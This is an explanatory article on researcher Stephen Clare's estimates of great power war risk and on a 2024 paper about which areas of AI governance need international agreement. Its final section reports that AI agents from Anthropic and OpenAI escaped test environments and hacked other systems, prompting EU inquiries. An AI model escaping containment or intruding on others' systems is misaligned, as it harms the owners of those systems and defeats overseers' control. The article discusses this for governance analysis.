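# Stephen Clare on great power conflict, international AI governance and AI safety reporting

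## Who Stephen Clare is and why he treats great power conflict as a risk factor

Stephen Clare is a researcher who writes about the risk of war between the world's most powerful states and about the international governance of artificial intelligence. His main claim about war is that rivalry between these states makes several other disasters more likely, including some that could happen without any fighting. He developed this argument in a 2021 report for donors and a 2022 post that turned it into a rough model, then wrote a long article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers aimed at large global problems.

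Clare studied arts and science at McMaster University and took a master's in natural resource sciences at McGill, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. By his own account, he was a program analyst at the United Nations Development Programme, an applied researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, and then a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation, where he worked with the philosopher William MacAskill on the book *What We Owe the Future*. He next joined the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and then GovAI, where he became research manager. By February 2026 he had left GovAI and was one of two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report, which gives his affiliation as "Independent" (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). He explained in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International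 AI Safety Report* (2026) that the writers are contracted by Mila, the research institute of the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio.

### The terms of the argument

Clare uses "great power" to mean a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them. Scholars don't agree on which states qualify. Clare counts the United States and China for their economies and military budgets, India largely for the power it may gain as it grows, and Russia for its nuclear arsenal and its readiness to use force abroad. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, he grants that one could add Japan, Brazil, Pakistan or several European states, and says he left them out for practical reasons.

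An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's long-term prospects. A risk factor raises the chance of several catastrophes, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself, much as high blood pressure raises the chance of strokes and heart attacks. Clare's interest in these categories comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on future generations are a key moral priority.

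To make a longtermist case for worrying about war, Clare has to show how a future conflict could do lasting damage that earlier ones did not. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, yet in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Clare (2022) points out that neither is noticeable on a graph of total world population. Past wars have been terrible, but they have not threatened the species, and recoveries have been surprisingly quick.

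### From tension to catastrophe

Clare argues that international tension can do harm even before a war starts. He follows the political scientist Barry O'Neill in defining tension as a shared worry among states about imminent conflict. He asks the reader to imagine a "tension metre" that would read low in the years after the Soviet Union fell and highest during a world war, and to consider how much more worrying the coming decades would look if the reading were high. In 1974, three researchers proposed building one by comparing actual with predicted military spending, but Clare knows of no attempt to take the idea further. When tension is high, he argues, governments that expect to fight each other find it harder to cooperate on common problems, and they put money into dangerous technologies that they might otherwise have left alone or developed with more care.

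Clare's main example is the Cold War, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The world's stock of nuclear warheads still grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and agents escaped from its research facilities and killed dozens of people. There were also close calls. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 on its way to collect data on Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and nuclear-armed American F-102s took off to protect it, but the pilot corrected his course before they met. Clare argues that accidents happen at any level of tension, but leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to mistake an accident for one.

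This is good evidence that rivalry alone can lead to a massive buildup of weapons, but weaker evidence that it stops cooperation, since the superpowers also signed arms control treaties. Clare's more recent cases are directly about cooperation. In 2022 China pulled out of climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan, and the Russian delegation reportedly held up work on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine. Both cases show negotiations suffering, but not how much more dangerous the world became as a result.

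Clare is unsure how much great power tension raises existential risk, or whether it always does. States that fear attack may develop defences faster, and those defences can help against accidents as well as deliberate attacks. A divided world may also try a wider range of policies, which makes it less likely that every country makes the same mistake. He thinks Covid-19 could have been worse had every country followed a policy like the American one. He concludes that it is possible that "a more tense world could be a safer one". He thinks on balance that tension raises existential risk, but he was uncertain enough about the breakdown of cooperation to leave it out of his 2022 model.

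If tension does lead to war, the war itself could be catastrophic. Nuclear weapons can kill tens of millions of people within hours, an engineered pathogen might be impossible to recall, and autonomous weapons could make fighting so fast that there is no time to negotiate. Clare thinks a war that ends humanity is very unlikely, but that the risk is still too high to ignore.

A war could also leave survivors so weakened that a later disaster, such as a pandemic, kills them all. Clare considers this unlikely because the war would have to be large enough to leave humanity extremely vulnerable but small enough to leave survivors, and the second disaster would have to arrive before they recovered. He puts the risk at around one in 10,000 even if a great power war happens.

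A war that threatens nobody with extinction can still settle who writes the rules afterwards. The victors of the Second World War took the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights all date from the war or the few years after it. A victorious dictatorship with modern surveillance tools might stay in power much longer than earlier ones could. In 2022 Clare again put the chance of this at about one in 10,000 given a war, multiplying a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world by a 1% chance that its hold is permanent. A victory can also do good, as Clare says the Allied victory in 1945 did, and this complicates some advice. If fascism was going to rise anyway, British and American rearmament in the 1930s was probably good for the long run, even if it made war more likely. Clare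 therefore bases his case on the effects he does not doubt are harmful, which are dangerous weapons development, mass death and a higher risk of global catastrophe.

The EA Forum's *Great power conflict* entry lists Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* under Clare's name, with the date 29 November 2021. The report describes five "pathways to catastrophe": catastrophes that global cooperation would otherwise have mitigated, technological disaster, nuclear war, totalitarian lock-in, and war followed by some later disaster. The first two can happen without a war, and they account for most of the risk in Founders Pledge's model, which uses subjective estimates for each step. The report concluded that because nuclear issues already had a fair amount of philanthropic money, donors had better opportunities in research and diplomacy on emerging technology, and in Track II diplomacy (meetings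 between scientists, businesspeople and other non-officials from rival countries).

In Clare's 2022 model, almost all the risk comes from states inventing transformative new weapons that somebody then deploys, causing an existential catastrophe. He thought it more likely than not that states would invent such weapons this century. Without a great power war, he gave a 5% to 30% chance that somebody deploys them, and a 0.1% to 15% chance that deployment ends in existential catastrophe. With a war, those ranges rose to 30% to 70% and 0.5% to 25%. War is a risk factor in the model because it makes both of these steps more likely, though they could also happen without it.

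It is also where the guesses are loosest, with the last range in the wartime chain spanning a factor of 50. Clare wrote that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model, and he accepted their complaints: it has no feedback loops, such as new weapons raising tension in their turn, and no place for rogue states or regional wars that draw the great powers in. I would add (if one may put it impersonally) 

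that the list of great powers sits oddly with this result. If new weapons carry nearly all the risk, a small state that leads in one of them could matter more than Russia does.

### Why states might fight anyway

War between nuclear-armed states looks suicidal, so the argument needs to explain why leaders would choose it. Clare takes an explanation from the economist Chris Blattman, whose 2022 book *Why We Fight* starts by observing that fighting harms both sides, so rivals nearly always do better to bargain. Blattman gives five reasons why bargaining fails. Leaders with unchecked interests may gain from a war that harms soldiers and citizens. Intangible incentives such as revenge, honour or status can make up for some of the harm. When strength is uncertain, states are tempted to bluff about it, and sometimes a rival does well to call the bluff. A government may also misjudge its rival and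 demand terms that the rival will not accept. The fifth reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that is fair today will not hold because one side is gaining power faster.

For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each. A war would settle the dispute permanently, do 10 worth of damage to each side, and be equally likely to go either way. War is therefore worth 40 to each on average, so both prefer an even split, which gives them 50. Now suppose one state is growing and will eventually have an 80% chance of winning. War will then be worth 70 to it, so it will accept no less than 70, leaving its rival at most 30. If the rival foresees this, it does better to fight now, for 40. The growing state may sincerely promise to keep to the even split, but nobody can enforce that promise later.

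Clare sees this problem as central to relations between the United States and China. China's economy has been growing faster and is already larger by some measures, so a deal over Taiwan or the running of international institutions that suits both governments today may later look unbalanced. Taiwan also creates intangible incentives on both sides. The United States is concerned with democratic ideals and its reputation for defending allies, while China is concerned with territorial integrity and past injustices.

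Researchers disagree about how dangerous such transitions are. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 historical power transitions and found that 12 ended in war, but Clare notes that most other analyses find a smaller effect and that the result depends on what counts as a transition. The argument also depends on a forecast that China will keep growing faster than the United States.

### A race for AI

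Advanced AI could produce the same problem much faster. The 80,000 Hours article gives three reasons why a government might fear falling behind. AI that can do most human jobs could make a rival's economy grow at an unprecedented rate. It could also strengthen the rival's military, and the ability to track or disable an opponent's nuclear arsenal would be especially destabilising. Finally, it could win the rival allies and cultural influence. A government that expects its rival to gain these advantages may be tempted to attack first, or to race to develop the technology itself and accept the risks of rushing. The article cites American export controls on advanced AI chips as evidence that this tension already exists. It also says that escalation is far from certain, since both countries could gain from agreements on AI.

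Clare may not have written the article's section on an AI race. The summary of the article that Clare posted on 7 July 2023 describes AI as a military technology to make safer and as a risk that foreign policy experts ought to understand, but it doesn't include the claim that AI could overturn the balance of power. The current article has a section on that subject, with a note that calls Joe Biden the "former" president, so somebody revised it after January 2025. 80,000 Hours names no editor and gives no date for the change. Although the article still uses Clare's "I" throughout, it is safer to treat this section as the organisation's present view.

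Clare was more cautious when writing under his own name in 2022. He did not think one could call military AI an arms race, and cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. He added that this could change if AI came to look more valuable or tensions rose.

### The case against working on it

Clare discusses at length the objection that great power conflict could be a large problem and still be a poor use of one more person's career. Most people already want to avoid war, and many work to prevent it for a living. The US State Department alone has about 13,000 Foreign Service members. Clare supposes that 250,000 US government employees work on broadly related issues, along with 10,000 people in think tanks and universities, and that 5% of their effort goes to the dangers he has in mind. That is equivalent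 to about 13,000 people, and including other countries could double or triple the figure. An earlier 80,000 Hours estimate put the number working on existential risks from AI at about 400. The 5% is a guess, but even at 1%, the war prevention field would be several times larger than the AI one.

It is also hard to know what to recommend. Scholars of international relations disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and cultural contact make states more peaceful, and nobody knows how accurate long-range forecasts of foreign policy are. Clare gives the example of nuclear deterrence. If nuclear weapons make a great power war *x* times deadlier and *y* times less likely, they reduce the expected harm only if *x* is smaller than *y*. He finds it plausible that both are around ten, so he cannot say whether the weapons have helped.

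Finally, one could work directly on a specific danger such as pandemics instead of trying to lower tension. Clare counts five risks that lower tension would reduce together: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. But he guesses that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least 10 times harder than cutting a specific risk by the same amount. Five times the benefit for ten times the difficulty makes work on conflict about half as good, which is presumably why he says a person would need to be two or three times more effective at it to prefer it. He calls the calculation very rough. It may even overstate the value of work on conflict, because reducing five risks at once is worth five times as much only if they are of similar size, and in his own model their sizes differ greatly.

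80,000 Hours now ranks great power conflict "among the top problems we'll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems". In 2023 it ranked the problem below its highest priorities, mainly because the problem seemed less neglected and harder to solve. The article still includes the guess that it is harder to solve, so the higher ranking must come from the new material about AI or from weighing these considerations differently.

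Clare responds that some problems within great power diplomacy are more neglected and easier to make progress on, though the field as a whole may be crowded. This is particularly true for people who combine foreign policy with a second subject such as biosecurity or AI. He advises them to aim for better decisions case by case, since few policies are clearly good in general. He also warns against assuming that somebody else will prevent a war because it would hurt nearly everyone. Arms companies profit from tension, and an unchecked leader can gain status from fighting while others suffer the consequences.

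Clare recommends five areas of work. The first is expertise in the riskiest bilateral relationships, especially the one between the United States and China, where Track II meetings can keep the two sides in contact after officials stop talking. He credits such meetings with helping to produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The second is crisis management, where the economist Thomas Schelling's research helped bring about the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Clare also wants closer study of important foreign policies, such as sanctions, deterrence and export controls on semiconductors, which may raise the chance of war as a side effect. The last two areas are international agreements on weapons of mass destruction and emerging military technology, and better control of such weapons within each state, so that a faulty sensor or a false alarm does not start a war. Clare's work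 has since moved towards international agreements, though more on AI in general than on weapons, and in 2024 he co-authored a paper on which parts of AI governance need them.

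## How likely and how deadly a great power war would be

The weight Clare's argument deserves depends partly on how likely a great power war is and how large it could become. He estimated both in 2022 and revised his figures a year later.

Clare starts from the historical record. The great powers have fought about two major wars a century for five hundred years, or a 2% chance each year. If that rate still held after 1945, the chance of reaching 2022 without another such war was 0.98 to the power 77, or 21%. That is low, but not low enough to show that the rate has changed. If the rate continues, there is a 79% chance of at least one major war by 2100.

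### Has the risk fallen since 1945?

Clare uses the term "constant risk hypothesis" for the view that the yearly chance of a great power war has not changed. He thinks the political scientist Bear Braumoeller makes the best case for it in the 2019 book *Only the Dead*. Braumoeller counted clashes in which both sides fired, adjusted for how many pairs of states were in a position to fight, and looked for years when the rate shifted by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars, and the rate fell only around 2000. Clare adds that states still answer to no world government and are still led by fallible people.

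The durable peace hypothesis is that there was a lasting fall in the chance of a great power war after 1945. Nuclear deterrence is one of the more plausible reasons. Most researchers agree that two nuclear-armed states are much less likely to go to war, though India and Pakistan fought a small one in 1999, and such states still have crises and minor clashes. Trade may also help. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett estimated that the growth of trade between the United States and China cut their risk of conflict by 27%. Clare suspects that such studies overstate the effect, and notes that world trade was at a record high just before the First World War. He was surprised by how strong the evidence is that democracies don't fight each other, but shared democracy cannot explain the Cold War peace, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy.

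Ben Garfinkel, commenting on Clare's estimates, argued that Braumoeller's evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from the Correlates of War dataset, which before 1920 counted a country as a state only if it had over 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. That leaves 23 states in 1816, all but two of them European, while a dataset with looser criteria has 135. Europe was also entering an unusually peaceful few decades after the Napoleonic Wars, so comparing it with the whole world in the late twentieth century could hide a real decline in war. Clare and his co-author Rani Martin later listed the missing states as a caveat in their own work. The objection does not affect the figure of two wars a century, which comes from separate research on the great powers, but it weakens the case for constant risk.

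### The calculation

Clare gave constant risk a starting probability of 65% and durable peace 35%, based on all the arguments but not on how long the peace had lasted. He assumed that durable peace means an 80% lower risk, or 0.4% a year. Bayes' rule then multiplies each starting probability by the chance of 77 peaceful years under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Constant risk | Durable peace |
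|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 years of peace | 21% | 73% |
| Weight after 77 years of peace | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |

Updating on the years of peace reverses the weights on the two forecasts, and averaging them with the new weights gives a 45% chance of a great power war by 2100. If Clare starts with 80% on constant risk, the estimate is 55%, and if he starts with 40%, it is 35%. He concedes that the starting weights are hard to set honestly, because people came up with many of the explanations for the peace after noticing it.

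He also says the range from 35% to 55% is probably too narrow, and it is, because both variants assume that a durable peace cuts the yearly risk by 80%, which is a guess. With the original starting weights, the chance of war by 2100 is 65% if a durable peace only halves the yearly risk and 29% if it cuts the risk by 95%.

It is also unclear which wars Clare's 45% forecast covers. The rate of two a century is for what the political scientist Jack Levy calls general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. Clare names the Korean War as the last in which soldiers from rival great powers fought each other, yet he treats 1945 to 2022 as unbroken peace. That is consistent if he is forecasting general wars, but then 45% is too low for great power wars of every size. If Korea counts as one war in those 77 years and the yearly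 rates stay the same, constant risk gets 73% of the weight and the forecast rises to 65%. Even that may be too low, because a count that includes smaller wars should start from a higher historical rate.

Levy's survey of seven earlier studies found an average of 1.5 general wars a century. Using that figure changes the forecast much less, from 45% to about 41%.

### The chance of war before 2050

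The 80,000 Hours article converts the 45% by 2100 into 22% by 2050, assuming that the probability is constant over time. A single constant yearly risk would give about 19%. The 22% is right if each hypothesis keeps its own constant rate, because the combined risk then starts at nearly 1% a year and falls with each peaceful year as the constant risk hypothesis becomes less credible.

Clare's own forecast in the article is higher, at about 30% before 2050. It covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of his four great powers on each side. The low threshold explains some of the difference from 22%. He also weighs other people's forecasts and the state of particular relationships, such as that between the United States and China.

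Many of those forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. In June 2023, its forecasts put the chance of war before 2035 at 17% for the United States and China and 19% for China and India, and the chance of war between the United States and Russia before 2050 at 20%. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one war would be about 46%. But they are probably not independent. If one of these wars happens, the others may well be more likely too, so the true figure should be lower.

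Metaculus was more pessimistic than the 22% estimate, although 80,000 Hours describes the two as in line. In March 2023, Metaculus users gave a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050, defined as a war that kills more than 10 million people and involves a large share of the world's economy or population. Clare's figure that year for a war that could reasonably be called World War III was 10%. All these forecasts are more than three years old, so they are useful for checking Clare's views in 2023 but are a poor guide to the risk now.

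Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a great power war this century at 23.5%, about half Clare's figure, partly because nuclear weapons have changed the incentives. But they gave a 25% chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, compared with his 10%. They were unsure whether that question covered only wars between great powers. If it did, their two answers are inconsistent, because a great power war that bad can't be more likely than a great power war of any size. Even so, they seem to have expected a war, if it came, to be much deadlier than Clare did.

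### How large wars get

Most wars stay fairly small. The Correlates of War data include 95 wars between states since 1816, with a median of 8,000 battle deaths. The mean is 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. The Second World War had almost 17 million battle deaths and about 66 million deaths including civilians.

Braumoeller and several other researchers describe this pattern with a power law. The chance that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −*k*, where *k* is estimated from past wars. If *k* is 0.5, a war ten times as deadly is about a third as likely, whatever the starting size. With a bell curve, by contrast, very large events soon become practically impossible. When *k* is below 1, as in all the estimates that Clare and Martin collected, the distribution has no finite average, and the only limit on a war's death toll is the number of people alive.

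Under Braumoeller's version, any new war has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 30 million battle deaths, nearly twice as many as in the Second World War. It has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of reaching 8 billion, which would be everyone. A death toll of 8 billion is over 250 times larger than one of 30 million but only about 17 times less likely.

To turn this into a forecast, Clare doubled the 1 in 3,300 figure, because the data leave out civilian deaths and a war could therefore kill everyone with far fewer battle deaths. Wars of all sizes have started about once every two years, so constant risk implies about 38 more by 2100 and a 2.3% chance of extinction. For durable peace, he assumed a fifth as many wars and half the chance that each causes extinction, which gives about 0.2%. He gives constant risk a 35% weight and durable peace 65%, so the combined chance is just under 1%, with more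 than four-fifths of it coming from constant risk. The same method gives about an 8% chance of a war twice as severe as the Second World War.

Clare had doubts about this model when he published it. It treats every war as a draw from the same distribution, even though a border clash between China and India could clearly grow larger than one between Belize and Guatemala. He also struggled to imagine the Second World War continuing until it killed every farmer in Australia.

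### Would a war stop before extinction?

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% or more of the population. In November 2022 Clare and Martin responded by examining the power law and the possible limits on a war's size. They found six papers and one book that fitted a power law to battle deaths, and the fit was plausible in all of them. But only two of the papers tried other distributions, and both found alternatives that also fitted. One, by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, found no reason to prefer the power law. The choice matters because curves that look alike over past wars can give very different odds for a war a hundred times larger.

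Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky found that the 13 deadliest international wars followed a different pattern from the rest, with enormous wars rarer than the power law would predict. They suggested that two things limit the largest wars: public pressure for peace, which grows as a war draws in more people, and the number of fronts and alliances that anyone can manage. Clare and Martin were not fully convinced by either explanation.

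Clare and Martin looked instead at weapons. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 may have killed around a quarter of Paraguay's people, but armies of that period could not have killed everyone on Earth. The two concluded that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and military AI have probably removed this limit, and that there is no death toll at which a war must stop.

This shows that an extinction-level war may be technically possible, but Koehler had asked why anyone would go on fighting. She replied that she meant the risk that remains after setting aside AI, biological and nuclear weapons, which 80,000 Hours covers separately. Clare answered that the risks are hard to separate, because better relations between the United States and China would reduce all of them. Koehler seems to be right about conventional war. By 2023 Clare was making a similar argument, writing that leaders would have enormous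 incentives to stop before killing everyone.

### How the estimates changed

In the 2023 article, Clare extended Braumoeller's model to 50 wars over the next century, which gives a 1.5% chance of extinction, and judged this too high. He then estimated the risk from each danger separately and added them up. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that nuclear weapons cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 0.01%, and Clare attributed half of that to major conflict. He assumed the same 0.005% for each of biological weapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025%. His final estimate of the chance of an extinction-level war was between 0.025% and 1%.

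The low end is hard to reconcile with his 2022 model of new weapons. That model's lowest wartime figures are a 30% chance that a transformative weapon is deployed and a 0.5% chance that deployment ends in catastrophe. If states have an even chance of inventing such a weapon and the chance of war is 45%, new weapons alone contribute about 0.03%, more than all five dangers together in the later sum. The earlier model counted every existential catastrophe, though, not only extinction.

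Clare also allowed for a war that leaves survivors but permanently worsens their future. Such a war is more likely than extinction, but its long-term effects are much less certain, so he guessed that the two risks are about equal. This doubled his estimate to between 0.05% and 2%.

| Published | What Clare was estimating | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | A war on the scale of the Second World War or larger | Next 100 years | About 1 in 3 |
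| February 2022 | A serious, direct conflict between great powers | By 2100 | About 35% |
| Later in 2022 | A direct great power conflict | By 2100 | 45% |
| Later in 2022 | A war as bad as the Second World War or worse | This century | About 10% |
| Later in 2022 | An extinction-level war | By 2100 | About 1% |
| 2023 | A great power war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | Before 2050 | About 30% |
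| 2023 | A war one could reasonably call World War III | Before 2050 | 10% |
| 2023 | An extinction-level war | This century | 0.025% to 1% |
| 2023 | A war that seriously damages the long-term future | This century | 0.05% to 2% |

The strangest change is that the estimated chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War falls from one in three to about one in ten within months. The 2021 figure combined three models: the historical rate, a power law of war sizes, and a version in which the risk fell after 1945. Founders Pledge first describes the result as the chance of "a major war", then adds that this means one on the scale of the Second World War or larger. It seems more likely that this description was too loose than that Clare changed his mind so quickly, though he warned in 2022 that he was "by no means an expert" and expected his views to evolve.

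### Grilo's estimate

The most detailed criticism came from Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the EA Forum. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo took annual battle deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population and kept the worst tenth of the years. He fitted 111 types of distribution to them and took the median forecast of the best 100, assuming that one civilian dies for every soldier. This gave a yearly extinction risk of 6.36 in 100 trillion. Clare's estimate of 1% by 2100 works out to about 1.2 in 10,000 a year, around two billion times higher.

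Almost all of this gap comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo fitted a power law, he got nearly the same yearly risk as Clare, but when he fitted a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, he got exactly zero. By his measure of fit, 102 of the curves matched the data almost perfectly, yet their forecasts ranged from zero to a 15.7% chance of extinction every year. The median is tiny because most of the forecasts are tiny, but the mean of the same 100 forecasts is about 0.13% a year, ten times Clare's figure.

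Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for many years, said that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". He told Grilo that a high score on that measure doesn't show that a curve suits this kind of data. Grilo had also argued that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. Clauset replied that chance affects the few largest events most, so they can seem rarer than predicted even when the power law is correct.

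Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high and that he should have allowed for other distributions. But he thought Grilo had overcorrected, and that one should use some kind of mean when it is so uncertain which distribution is right. Grilo answered that in a mean, a few extreme forecasts outweigh all the low ones.

Clare also doubted that past wars are a fair sample of future ones. About a third of the data come from before 1900, when a war across several continents with bombers and machine guns was impossible. Grilo replied that weapons have improved for centuries without a clear rise in the share of humanity that dies in conflict. That is a reasonable answer for conventional weapons, but we can learn little from past death tolls about an engineered pathogen that nobody has yet used.

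Clare also thought Grilo's figure was overconfident. It amounts to one extinction in more than 15 trillion years, which Clare could not reconcile with a world that has over 12,000 nuclear warheads, a war in Ukraine and a possible war over Taiwan. Grilo said the figure was only a starting point from historical data, before considering modern weapons, and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This only partly answers the objection, because Grilo also says it would take extraordinary evidence to move from that starting point to a substantial risk.

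A second analysis, Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), used a record of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. This time the estimate depended on how many years he included. A power law fitted to the worst 48% of years again gave about the same risk as Clare's, while one fitted to the worst 32 years gave about 9 in a trillion a year. Grilo prefers the second, since the worst years should be the best guide to even worse ones. But even in the worst year on record, conflicts killed only about 1% of humanity, and he had to use rough guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, to correct the early figures for missing conflicts.

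Grilo calculated that for the yearly extinction risk to be as high as Clare estimated, a war that kills a tenth of humanity within a year must have about a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone. This is his best argument, and it doesn't depend on choosing a curve by how well it fits. Clare found this framing compelling. He thought 15% was high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his original estimate might be about ten times too high. Grilo thought the error was much larger. A tenfold cut would bring Clare's 1% down to about 0.1%, the figure the Samotsvety forecasters had given for extinction.

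## Which parts of AI governance need international agreement

Clare sees international agreements as one way to make rivalry between great powers less dangerous, though they are slow to negotiate. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that cooperation between states is complex and resource-intensive, so not every AI issue deserves it. The paper identifies four factors that make cooperation worthwhile and uses them to assess nine policy areas.

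The costs of international agreement are easy to underrate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, itself a product of cooperation between governments, lists several: states give up some sovereignty, negotiations between countries with different values take a long time, and there is less room to experiment with different rules. The last is related to Clare's earlier point that a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere.

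### Four reasons to cooperate

A cross-border externality is an effect that a decision made in one country has on people in another. If a company trains a model in one country and criminals use it to attack hospitals in another, the first country suffers little of the damage, so its government has too little reason to prevent it.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. If a government requires expensive safety tests, a developer may leave for a neighbouring country that requires none. The first country then loses the investment but still faces the risk. Governments that fear this may all set weaker rules than they would like. UNU's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns of a "regulatory race to the bottom" for this reason.

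Some states lack the capacity to govern AI alone. Testing an advanced model takes specialists and a lot of computing power, and few governments have both. Other countries could rely on a shared testing body or on results from a government they trust.

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules and technical systems to work together. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical standards, gives the example of a system that one country classes as low risk and another as high risk. The system's developer then has to repeat assessments and may not know which rules to follow.

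Externalities and arbitrage can stop national rules from keeping people safe, whereas interoperability is largely about cost and trade. An area could therefore score well on the framework because common rules would save companies money, even if they made nobody much safer.

### Nine areas of policy

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from internationalisation in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in four. The verdicts in the table are theirs, but the reasons are reconstructed from the four factors, which the authors may weigh differently.

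| Area | Benefits of internationalisation | A likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Strong | A customer turned away in one country can rent computing power in another |
| Content provenance (showing where an image, video or text came from) | Strong | Fakes spread across borders, and a label is useless to software that cannot read it |
| Model evaluations | Strong | Few governments can test advanced models, and separate national tests duplicate work |
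| Incident monitoring | Strong | A failure in one country can warn others that use the same model |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | A careless developer can endanger people abroad or move to avoid strict rules |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | Data crosses borders, but countries disagree about how much privacy people should have |
| Data provenance (recording where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | Common records would help, but copyright and licensing laws differ |
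| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | A few states control the supply, and buyers and sellers want different things |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | Unfair treatment depends partly on local law and on who lives in a country |

An important problem can still have a low rating here. Bias in a hiring system can ruin somebody's prospects, but a national regulator may be able to deal with it. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the paper, recommends national governance or "less internationalisation" in the four weaker areas. Internationalisation is therefore a matter of degree. Governments can share definitions, accept each other's test results, or set up a joint agency with inspectors, giving up more independence with each step.

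"Lower or mixed" also covers two different situations. If the benefits of cooperation are low, governments can leave the area out of international agreements. If they are mixed, there may be strong reasons for cooperation as well as reasons against it, and a narrow agreement among a few states could still be very valuable.

### Compute providers and chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Many developers rent it from cloud companies, so those companies are a useful place to look for dangerous projects. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the United States regulate these providers somewhat as it regulates banks. Providers would collect information about their customers, watch for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matches a high-risk profile that the government sets.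 The Department of Commerce would run the scheme, and the United States would encourage other countries to adopt compatible rules.

All four factors apply to such a scheme. The harm from a dangerous model may fall anywhere. A customer who wants to avoid checks can look for a provider in a country that doesn't require them. Providers with data centres in many countries would find it easier to follow one set of checks than a dozen. Capacity is also very uneven, because a government can only regulate the data centres on its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines the divide between states that host AI computing and states that don't. A country without data centres has to rely on other governments to watch the providers. A worldwide scheme that covered only providers would still miss developers that own their computers.

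Chip distribution, or who can obtain the hardware, looks like a similar problem. A chip sold to a reckless developer can put people everywhere at risk, and buyers can get round one country's restrictions by going through another. But the politics differ, because the few states that control the supply of advanced chips can restrict sales without the consent of other countries, as the United States already does. A wider agreement would mean asking the excluded countries to accept restrictions on their own access to chips.

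Belfield (2025) is more hopeful about a treaty on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on export controls and follow the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. A chip treaty would presumably need a similar bargain, such as guaranteed access to computing power under supervision. Imitative proposals like this seem to deserve a mixed verdict. The benefits could be large, but only if the sellers offer something the buyers want.

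### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

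The incidents are a good test of the framework because incident monitoring is one of its five strong areas. The case for cooperation is clearest on externalities. An agent that a company is testing in one country can enter computers in another, and the victim's government may not find out unless somebody reports it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that most rules and standards give responsibility for monitoring an AI system to the organisations that build or use it, because they have the operational data. Outside bodies that track incidents are still needed to find what companies miss and hold them to account. A company that has lost control of an agent may also have reasons to disclose little about the incident.

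Countries' uneven capacity to regulate AI companies is another reason for international agreement on sharing reports. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A small country outside the EU has no comparable power over an American AI company, even if an AI agent hacks into its hospitals' systems, so it would benefit greatly from a right to see reports filed elsewhere.

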